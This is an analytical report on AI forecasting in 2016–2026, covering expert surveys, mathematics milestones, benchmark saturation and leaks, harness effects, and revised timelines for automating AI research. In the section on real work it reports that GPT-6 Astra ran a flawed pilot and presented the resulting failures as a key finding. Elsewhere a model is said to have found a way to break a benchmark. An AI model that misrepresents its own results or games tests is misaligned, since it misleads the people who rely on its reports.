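In 2023, people discussing a bet on whether AI would soon win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad disagreed about what a win would mean. The person betting on AI thought people would have no fundamental advantage left once AI could beat them at mathematics. A sceptic expected systems that were extremely good at mathematics but "generally incompetent at most real world tasks", like Go programs. A third participant, whose view was in between, would have been surprised if getting from a gold medal to AI that could transform research took more than 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power, or equivalent progress in algorithms.

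In July 2024, two special-purpose DeepMind systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and one solution took three days. The gold-medal scores of 35 in July 2025 came from general reasoning models that read the problems in ordinary English and wrote their proofs within the contest's time limit. All the models failed the 2025 contest's sixth and hardest problem, as Cotra noted in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

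At the start of 2026, Cotra gave about an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest Olympiad problem that year, and about a 20% chance that it could write a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By mid-August, AI had solved the Olympiad problem and had arguably reached the second milestone too. Over about two months, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, though several people told Cotra that the agents still couldn't explain their results well enough to write the papers. Navier–Stokes followed in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November, only 14 and 16 months after the first gold-medal score.

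This was much faster than a reasonable extrapolation would have suggested. The participant in the middle of the 2023 discussion estimated that the hardest research problems take people 100 to 1,000 times as long as Olympiad problems, which are allotted an hour and a half each. Going from Olympiad problems to those research problems would take about seven to ten doublings of the time horizon. At one doubling every 135 days, the pace Greenblatt measured in 2025, that would take two and a half to almost four years.

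The comparison is not quite fair, because a 50% time horizon requires success half the time, while a company working on open problems can try many of them repeatedly and publish only the successes. Computer checking makes failures easy to discard, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many failed attempts it made to get its October results. The speed of the sequence is therefore better evidence about fields where one success in a thousand attempts is valuable, such as drug discovery or the search for better algorithms, than about ordinary jobs.

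Progress outside mathematics was slower. When Cotra scored ten predictions in August, AI was far ahead of them in mathematics, a little ahead in computer games and game design, and roughly on schedule in video and logistics. Cotra couldn't tell whether AI could organize a child's birthday party, but thought it was clearly far from being able to organize a wedding.

### What AI researchers had expected

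The organisation AI Impacts has surveyed researchers several times about when AI will manage particular tasks and when it will reach "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, of 352 researchers in May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo's victory. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares it with a survey in 2022 and one of 2,778 researchers in October 2023.

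The 2016 forecasts, from a survey of 352 experts, at first seemed to hold up well. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that the experts' answers implied AI would be able to do 9 of the survey's 32 tasks by early 2023, and that it could do 10. AI was ahead of the forecasts in writing and coding, and behind in games and robotics. The forecasts would have scored worse if the predicted time to each task had been multiplied or divided by 1.5.

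However, Levermore gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, or 0.19 in another version of the report. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. The researchers did only slightly better than someone who said 50% every time, who would score 0.25. Their total was nearly correct because errors in both directions largely cancelled out.

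The 2022 survey looked worse within months. A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* complained that by the end of the year ChatGPT could do several tasks that researchers had put about five years away, and that AI could already do at least one such task when they were surveyed. The reader suspected that the 2016 survey had succeeded by luck. Alexander (2023), in *Through a glass darkly*, also contrasts the first survey, which looked accurate, with the unreliable repeat.

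Mathematics produced the largest errors. The table shows when the combined forecasts gave each task a 50% chance.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam, a hard university mathematics contest | 2050 | By 2033 | In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, on which the best human got 90 |
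| Routinely find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2045 | Arguably 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium problem, with no human help | Not asked | 2050 | 2026, if the help from mathematicians doesn't disqualify it |

The 2016 figures for the first two tasks come from only 45 and 31 people. The Riemann proof doesn't strictly meet the condition about human help, because Alpöge guided it. But the 2023 survey defined a task as feasible once a leading company could do it within a year if it tried. A result in September 2026 therefore implies that the proof was feasible by September 2025, less than two years after researchers had put it 27 years away.

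People who had already seen the Olympiad gold medals did only slightly better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report from a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave it 81% or more and another quarter gave it 30% or less. The median forecast works out to 4% a year if the 60% is spread evenly over the fifteen years.

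### Whether dates for human-level AI moved too

The surveys don't show that researchers who bring forward their dates for tasks also bring forward their dates for human-level AI by a similar proportion.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of AI beating people at every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of the same | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines could do every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

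Between 2016 and 2022, AI learned to write passable essays and predict the shapes of proteins, while the 50% date moved by one year and the 10% date became four years later. In a separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers expected AI to do several tasks sooner than in the 2016 survey. For example, they put a bestselling novel by an AI in 2034, compared with a 2016 forecast of 2059 as calculated in *Forecasting AI Progress*, or 2049 as calculated in the 2016 survey itself. But their date for human-level AI was 2060, almost the same as in 2016. Those who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined date for human-level AI from 2062 to 2076, though there were so few of them that this could be chance.

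The lack of change in forecasts up to 2022 may have been reasonable. If AI was reaching milestones about as fast as researchers had expected, as Levermore's count suggests, they had learned little about the general pace of AI progress.

The jump in 2023 is harder to explain. Forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The forecast for publishable theorems hardly changed. Yet the forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, and the one for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Researchers may have been reacting to the fact that a single system, GPT-4, could now do many of the tasks. They forecast each task separately, so the task forecasts couldn't reflect this. Or they may have had no firm view about human-level AI, and their answers shifted with the change in mood after ChatGPT.

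The second explanation has considerable support in the data. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, but the forecasts for the two were 69 years apart in 2023. Asking for a probability by a given year, instead of the year for a given probability, raised the median forecast wait for human-level AI from 17 years to 34. But Grace and colleagues point out that 34 years was still shorter than the combined forecast from 2022, so the wording can't account for the whole shift.

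As a group, the surveyed researchers also expected research mathematics to be among the last things AI would learn. In both 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for AI proving publishable theorems was just two years before the date for human-level AI, though different people answered the two questions.

If we count 2026 as the year AI reached the mathematics milestone, keeping the two-year gap would put human-level AI in 2028. The shared-speed model from the previous section, with equal uncertainty about pace and task, gives about 2032. But under that model, a milestone expected to take 22 years would arrive within three only about once in 5,000 cases, a deviation of three and a half standard deviations. It is much more likely that researchers had little idea how hard mathematics would be for AI. Most of the forecasting error would then be specific to mathematics, so the date for human-level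 AI should move earlier by less than the model suggests.

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the series, told AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that its results should be out soon. More recently, in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The panel's definition requires AGI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The definitions and respondents differ too much to compare this date directly with the 2047 forecast from the 2023 survey, but the Olympiad medals had clearly not persuaded most of the panel that AGI was near.

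### Telling good indicators from bad ones

Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years of 1957. In 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, searched through logical formulas for eight days and proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open for about sixty years. It was a real research result, but the program couldn't do other kinds of mathematics, let alone other kinds of work, and the theorem didn't lead to more general AI. A forecaster whose milestone was "AI proves a theorem that mathematicians couldn't" would have had to count it as reached thirty years before the Riemann proof.

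A forecaster should therefore specify the kind of system in the milestone. Suppose the milestone is Olympiad gold by 2025, and the forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance. If AGI will arrive by 2035, they give a general model a 70% chance of winning gold first and a special-purpose system a 10% chance. If it won't, they give each a 25% chance. Recording only that AI won gold gives a likelihood ratio of 80 to 50 and raises the forecast to 41%. Recording the kind of system as well raises it to 55% if a general model won, but lowers it to 15% if a special-purpose system did, because a general model would probably have won first if AGI were close. These figures are invented, but they show that the same milestone can justify raising or lowering the forecast, depending on the kind of system that reaches it.

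In practice, systems lie between the two extremes. AlphaGo was narrow but its methods were general, and Claude is a general model that needed a mathematician's guidance to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster can learn more by checking what else the same system does without redesign, and what its makers do with the same methods over the next year or two. GPT-4.5 and the models that solved Winograd schemas do well on this check, Deep Blue and EQP fail it, and AlphaGo passes only because of what its successors did. Waiting for the answer leaves the forecaster with less warning time.

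Breadth also helps with a problem Cotra raises about these lists. Forecasters choose tasks that are easy to specify, and these are disproportionately easy for AI because developers can also specify them and train for them. This is one reason Cotra didn't automatically raise the odds of more extreme developments after AI reached the milestones on the list 30% to 50% faster than expected. Success on a messy task like the wedding, which nobody has trained AI to do, would be harder to dismiss.

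The historical evidence for this is thin. Every general-purpose success in the table dates from 2019 or later and comes from large language models, so the effect of generality can't be separated from the effect of one unusually productive technology. The seven milestones are closer to two or three independent cases than to seven.

People also remember a selective set of milestones. Chess and Go are famous because AI reached them and someone had made a quotable prediction. The 2016 survey contains less famous tasks, such as folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant, which researchers expected AI to manage by about 2022. AI missed that date without anyone drawing lessons about general intelligence. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions and gives a different impression. Of the five it had settled by September 2026,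 only Olympiad gold had come true, while broader predictions, including AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, had failed.

Finally, history can inform only one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio. AI reached four of the milestones in their present form (chess, Go, Winograd schemas and driverless taxis) at least five years ago. On most definitions, none of them led to AGI within five years, which shows that impressive milestones can occur while AGI is still more than five years away. Nobody has yet been able to observe how often they occur when AGI is close.

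## Judging what a passed benchmark showed

When AI passes a well-known benchmark, someone usually answers that the result means little. The answer tends to combine five claims:

- Developers trained their system for that test.
- Test questions had leaked into the training data.
- Tasks that are easy to specify and grade are easier for AI than the work they stand for.
- The success shows that the task was easier than people thought.
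- The best systems now score near the maximum, so the test no longer separates them.

Training for the test, leaked questions, easy grading and an easy task all make a pass more likely even if transformative AI is far off, so the pass should change the forecast less. Saturation, by contrast, only limits what later scores on the same test can show. Once everyone in a class has passed the driving test, it can't show who drives best, but each pass is still evidence that that person can drive.

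### What saturation does to a forecast

The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, has risen most of the way to 100% in under two years. It was 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in January 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools. The exam's makers have also issued a refined set of questions called HLE-Diamond, on which GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second to Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

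Forecasters could learn from this exam while scores were still rising. In early 2025, a forecaster could have written down when they expected a system to score 50%, then learned from how early it happened. If the best systems reach the high nineties, nobody will be able to repeat that exercise on this exam, but what forecasters learned from earlier scores will still be valid.

The starting score of 8% deserves some suspicion, though, because Phan and colleagues tried proposed questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. Any test built this way begins near zero. A new model that was no better than the old ones, but had different gaps in its knowledge, would have scored higher than they did. The first few points of the increase are therefore weak evidence of progress, but the selection of questions can hardly explain a score of 74%.

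Other tests can no longer measure progress because models score at or near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. Test makers can write harder tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark covering eleven valuable fields, from chip design to law, on which the best model scored 12%. But scores on a new test can't be compared directly with scores on the old one, so a forecaster who was following the old test has to estimate all the probabilities again.

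### Training for the test

ARC-AGI is a good case for studying test preparation because the AI researcher François Chollet designed it to resist preparation. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers shouldn't help.

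Even so, systems that can do almost nothing else get respectable scores. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports a score of 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 for a program with no neural network.

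A purpose-built system can also start from a general model, which makes its score harder to interpret. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes coding agents built around the open language model Qwen that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 with limited hardware and no internet access. Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the same contest's hidden puzzles was 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. Some of that rise must come from better open models, which are evidence of progress in AI generally, and some from contestants getting better at this particular test, but the scores alone don't show how much comes from each.

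Outsiders can rarely tell what the large companies' models were trained on. Training for a test can also teach the skill being tested. A student who practises for a driving test does learn to drive, and a model that practises on enough varied puzzles may learn to solve puzzles. Evaluators can find out whether a model has learned the skill by testing it on tasks that need the same skill but that no developer had a reason to train for.

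### Leaks, faults and settings

A leak weakens a benchmark result more than practice does, because a system that has seen the answers may need no skill at all. The public evidence more often shows that a leak was possible than that one happened. In January 2025 Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems and solutions, although Epoch kept some back. In December 2025 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI, noticed that Google's Gemini 3 was using the test's standard colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned colours. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC-AGI material. Familiarity with the format gives it some advantage, but doesn't show that the hidden puzzles had leaked.

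Leaked answers can't explain the most striking results of 2026. Olympiad problems are new each year, and nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to leak. Unsolved problems and newly written questions are the safest milestones for forecasters who worry about contamination.

A test can also be faulty. A wrong answer key lowers scores, while a loophole lets a model score higher without having the skill being tested. In October 2026 Epoch AI began to publish audits of other people's benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report four new verdicts, one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and say that another four benchmarks lacked enough information for a verdict. GPT-6 Astra also found what Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls a creative way to break Epoch's own board game benchmark.

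The largest discrepancy of the year came from how ARC Prize ran a test. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with simple games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with another. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories. The whole test cost about $19,000 with that harness, compared with $26,000 with the standard one.

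*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives the harness too much credit. The harness can't work out the rules of a game, and a person who forgot most of their thoughts after every move would do badly too. MindStudio makes the better criticism that OpenAI's launch chart compared the 99.9% with scores older models got under less favourable conditions. Anyone using that chart to measure the speed of progress would attribute some of the harness's effect to the model.

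The same problem had earlier made AI look worse than it was. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had done poorly partly because the official harness didn't retain its reasoning. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI changed the settings. Forecasters who had moved their AGI forecast later because of that spring's low scores were reacting partly to a configuration choice, so failures should be checked as carefully as passes.

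### Scores and real work

Of the five claims, the one about easy grading has the best recent evidence. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that benchmark designers often use only easily graded tasks and calibrate them against earlier AI systems rather than people. To see how much this matters, they gave six models eleven tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standards they apply to employees.

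In October the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. The criteria they met may have been the easy ones, so the score doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The AI systems generally did better at clearly defined work like coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement.

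The following month, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two models roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

Two models can tie on an index and differ at work partly because an average hides what each is good at. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows this for the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the index's mathematics benchmarks, but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Another possible reason is that gains on benchmarks don't always carry over to other tasks. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Astra five points more than GPT-6 Astra on its own index, while Epoch's average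 for OpenAI's best model stayed at 65%. With so few tasks, all from one research organisation, a couple of unusual results could account for much of the 17 points. The exact figure therefore matters less than the fact that no model met the standard.

Benchmark results are still connected to useful work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can match a paid professional on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, with human judges comparing the results. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index came out. Better supporting software probably contributed to the rise. Epoch, too, had to drop a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates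 that step in its own work.

The evidence fits a delay between AI doing well on a benchmark and doing the corresponding job. For a forecaster predicting when AI will do most human work, this delay is a reason to assign a high probability to a benchmark pass even if that point is far away. The delay will vary in length from task to task, and it could end suddenly. If AI's work meets 90% of the standard, someone still has to check and repair it, but once AI reliably meets the full standard, they can hand over the whole task. A modest further rise in average scores could therefore let AI take over a number of tasks at about the same time.

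### Why early successes tend to be the easy ones

Yudkowsky made the best argument that success shows a task was easy, though he made it in a 2017 essay urging people to take AGI more seriously. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence an impressive task needs or whether it has a shortcut, so the first impressive tasks that AI manages will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. On this account, AI's success at chess showed mainly that chess was easier than people had thought.

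The shared-speed model from the section on question ladders shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a forecaster watches ten milestones, expecting each after 24 months and the distant event after 96. The general pace of AI is exactly as expected, and only the difficulty of each task varies, independently and by the amount assumed in that section. The earliest of the ten will then typically be reached after about 13 months. A forecaster who noticed only that milestone, and attributed half of the surprise to a faster general pace, would bring the distant event forward from 96 months to 71, even though nothing had happened to justify a change.

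The forecaster can avoid this by also considering the other nine milestones. If progress is at the expected pace, fewer than one of the ten should be reached within 13 months on average, so a single early success is unremarkable. If four have been reached by then, progress is probably faster than expected. "It was easier than we thought" is a good explanation for one early success among ten, but it becomes less convincing as more milestones are reached early.

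### The fire alarm dispute

Yudkowsky's main point in 2017 was that no event would ever make people agree that AGI was near. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. People look to one another to see whether alarm is acceptable. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, even though it is often weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under the door. Yudkowsky expected AI to produce plenty of disputable evidence, but nothing that would work like a fire alarm.

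Yudkowsky also thought that experts who were confident AGI was far away had no model of progress to support that view. At a conference, he asked a panel that had agreed AGI was distant to name the least impressive achievement they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, one person tentatively suggested a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything, and another tentatively suggested a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas. (The Winograd prediction seems to have held, though not by much, since AI passed 90% in 2019.) Yudkowsky argued that if the panel couldn't say what was impossible in two years, they had no basis for saying what was impossible in ten. He added that two years before he flew, Wilbur Wright had thought powered flight was fifty years away.

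Mowshowitz accepted that there would be no alarm, but thought Yudkowsky had been unfair to the panel. Answering the question means searching through everything AI might fail to do and picking the least impressive, which takes time even for someone with a perfect model. Anyone who answered also risked looking foolish, especially because Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room and could set his company to work on whatever they named.

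Mowshowitz also argued that someone could reasonably be impressed by AI's advances without changing a long-range forecast much. For example, a person might think that machine learning will master a great many tasks but lacks something AGI needs. That person would mostly learn from each new success how hard the task was, though the success should still change their forecast, perhaps only a little.

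A commenter on Mowshowitz's reply objected that such a model can't be tested. If its forecast stays the same whether AI succeeds or fails, no result counts against it. If its forecast date for AGI moves later after failures but never earlier after successes, it breaks the balancing rule. And one can say "the problem was easier than expected" about any achievement.

We can test the objection with numbers using Milestone A, the research task from the earlier example with a 30% forecast of AGI. Suppose the forecaster realizes that developers may train for the test, and raises the chance of a pass without AGI from 50% to 75%. The middle column of the table shows the result.

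| | Milestone A as before | Training for the test matters only if AGI isn't coming | Training for the test halves the chance of a miss either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass if AGI is coming | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Chance of a pass if it isn't | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Overall chance of a miss | 38% | 20.5% | 19% |
| Forecast after a pass | 44% | 34% | 35% |
| Forecast after a miss | 8% | 15% | 8% |

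A pass now raises the forecast only to 34%, which is consistent with Mowshowitz's position, but a miss lowers it only to 15%, instead of 8%. A forecaster who discounts the pass must also discount the miss, because they now have less reason to connect the test with AGI.

The last column shows an exception. If training for the test would also turn half of the misses into passes in a world where AGI is coming, a miss is as strong evidence as before, and the forecast still falls to 8%. But a miss is then only half as likely. A forecaster who discounts the pass and still drops to 8% after a miss can't also keep the old 38% chance of missing. If they did, they should expect their forecast to average 24% after the result, so their current 30% would already be too high.

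So the commenter was right about lopsided updates, but wrong to suggest that small ones make a model untestable. The forecaster in the middle column might still have to halve a 30% forecast. But they lose most of their reason to watch this milestone, because its value of information falls from 13% of the maximum to about 3%. Someone who gets a similar result for every milestone on offer should look for others. If machine learning lacks something that AGI needs, as in a sceptical model of the kind Mowshowitz described, there should be tasks that it keeps failing, and the model's defenders can name them as milestones.

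The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was a fair test of Yudkowsky's prediction about what people will agree on. The model scored 99.9% on a benchmark with AGI in its name. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) settled on "proto-AGI", citing the lack of evidence about open-ended invention and most economically valuable work. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) called the score impressive but no proof of AGI. So there was evidence, but no agreement that AGI had arrived. A forecaster can still work out a likelihood ratio without that agreement.

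### Checks to make, and how to spot a moved goalpost

Most of the work of judging a pass is easier to do beforehand, when nobody yet knows which answer they will want. The forecaster should write down what kind of system has to pass, which tools and settings it may use, and whether the questions will be new or hidden. They should separately estimate how likely AI is to pass by a narrow route, such as a purpose-built system or heavy practice, because people tend to remember this possibility only after a pass. They should also name one or two related tasks that a system with the real skill should be able to do.

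The first thing to check after a pass is whether the system scores similarly on questions the developer could not have seen. The second is whether earlier systems were tested under the same conditions, because otherwise the size of the jump is unknown. Waiting a few days can also help, since Constantin reports that five metrics changed after the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

The neighbouring tasks come last and may matter most. The forecaster who moved to 34% after a discounted pass on milestone A might next give the same system a messier version of the task, one that a person has to grade. They might put its chance of success at 70% if AGI is coming and 30% if it isn't. Success would then raise the forecast from 34% to 55%, and failure would lower it to 18%. In this example, the follow-up should move the forecast much further than the pass itself, though few people would report it. Epoch's work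 tasks serve as this kind of follow-up for the benchmarks in its index.

Discounting a pass is fair if the reason for doing so would have been equally valid before AI passed. It helps if the person gave the reason in advance, but a new reason can also be sound, such as the discovery that the test had leaked into the training data. Someone with a fair discount can also say how much the pass should still change the forecast, is equally sceptical of failures, and names a result that would persuade them. A critic who is moving the goalposts usually does none of this. They treat the test as important while AI is failing it, call it meaningless once AI passes, and offer either no replacement or one they will dismiss in the same way.

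Marcus's reaction in September does well by this standard. Marcus praised the model but also predicted that it would have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world, and would do best where a computer can check the answers. Epoch's two rounds of tests in the following months largely supported this prediction, as did the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The prediction also commits Marcus to dropping this particular reason for discounting benchmarks if models start to meet the employee standard on open-ended work.

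ARC Prize is harder to judge. It has responded to each success with a more demanding test, and Case and Danger already sketch ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* now describes the first two versions as measures of "passive fluid intelligence", which is more modest than the name ARC-AGI suggests. A critic could reasonably ask why ARC Prize keeps having to replace its tests of progress towards AGI.

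But Chollet had already written in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model did well on ARC-AGI-1, that passing the test did not amount to AGI. He wrote that AGI would be here when nobody could any longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize's account of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with this. In it, ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and says the tests measure the remaining gap. People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. The goal has therefore stayed the same while the tests have changed, which seems fair.

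The rule is less helpful to forecasters, because it is met only once such tasks run out. Before then, they can watch how long each test lasts. ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019 and lasted about five years. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 reached 99.9% less than six months after launch, though only with the more generous harness. Developers now put far more money and attention into these tests, which explains part of the change. But if each version had simply been easier than it looked, we would expect the makers to learn from their mistakes and build tests that last longer, and so far the tests have lasted less time. How long ARC-AGI-4 lasts would be a better milestone than a score on it, provided forecasters write down the figure they expect before the test comes out.

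## How forecasters revised their timelines in 2025 and 2026

Most people who published revised AI forecasts in 2025 and 2026 were following the same measure, METR's time horizon for software tasks, but they revised by very different amounts. Ryan Greenblatt lengthened his timelines and then shortened them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines in the spring of 2026 and again, sharply, in November. AI progressed faster than Ajeya Cotra had predicted, but she kept her boldest forecasts the same. A large panel of experts barely changed its forecasts.

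| As of | Model | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%, 25 minutes at 80% |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours at 50% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours at 50% |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% |
| November 2026 | The best public models | Up to 27 hours at 50%, on new and harder tasks |

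tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed the figures for GPT-5. The November figure comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, who estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR changed its tasks along the way, so the rows aren't all on one scale. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would mean a doubling time of nearly eight months, which contradicts METR's own trend.

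METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the current rate, which matters little to a forecast several years out.

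However, equal doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. The longest horizon was already about an hour in March 2025, so later doublings were probably harder to achieve than many of the earlier ones.

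### Greenblatt moves later, then earlier

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave the full automation of AI research and development about a 25% chance of happening by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. In August, after GPT-5 came out, he lowered these to about 15% and 45%.

Greenblatt guessed that time horizons would double every 170 days, and thought AI might begin to speed up AI research substantially once it could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. A working month is about 167 hours, and GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, so AI was nearly nine doublings short. At 170 days each, those doublings would take four years, until about the middle of 2029. Reaching month-long tasks by the start of 2028 would have required a doubling every 96 days, which Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance.

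Greenblatt's median estimate was about two years to go from month-long benchmark tasks to AI that could do all research engineering, then between three months and a year and a half to automate the rest of the research. Adding the middle of these estimates puts full automation around mid-2032, which fits a forecast of slightly under 50% for the start of 2033.

Both cuts came mainly from Greenblatt's loss of confidence in very fast progress before 2029. His probability of full automation by 2029 fell from 25% to 15%, but his forecasts for the following four years hardly changed. At the start of 2025, they implied a 33% chance that full automation would arrive in those years if it had not arrived by 2029 (25 points out of the remaining 75). After GPT-5, they implied a 35% chance (30 out of 85).

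One reader asked whether one model was enough to support this conclusion, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. Greenblatt was also relying on the whole year's trend, but the objection looks stronger in hindsight because by spring 2026 he put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly three and a half months, and the guess of 170 days looked too long.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives Greenblatt's reasons for reversing course. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had exceeded his expectations, and Opus 4.6 exceeded them again within months. He had also set AI agents to work on two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work with an hour or two of initial written guidance and some nudging.

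These projects suit AI because an agent can write tests for its own work and keep fixing mistakes until the tests pass. Greenblatt had expected the 50% time horizon on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but he now thinks it is about 20 times as long.

Greenblatt's forecast for full automation by the end of 2028 rose to about 26%, almost exactly where it had been at the start of 2025. The odds doubled, but they didn't rise further despite the large error about time horizons, because most AI research, unlike easily checked programming, needs expensive experiments or judgement about which ideas to try. Greenblatt thinks AI's judgement is improving much more slowly than its general ability to work as an agent. He therefore expects AI that excels only at easily checked programming to speed up research moderately before something else holds it back.

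### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Its forecasts centre on an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

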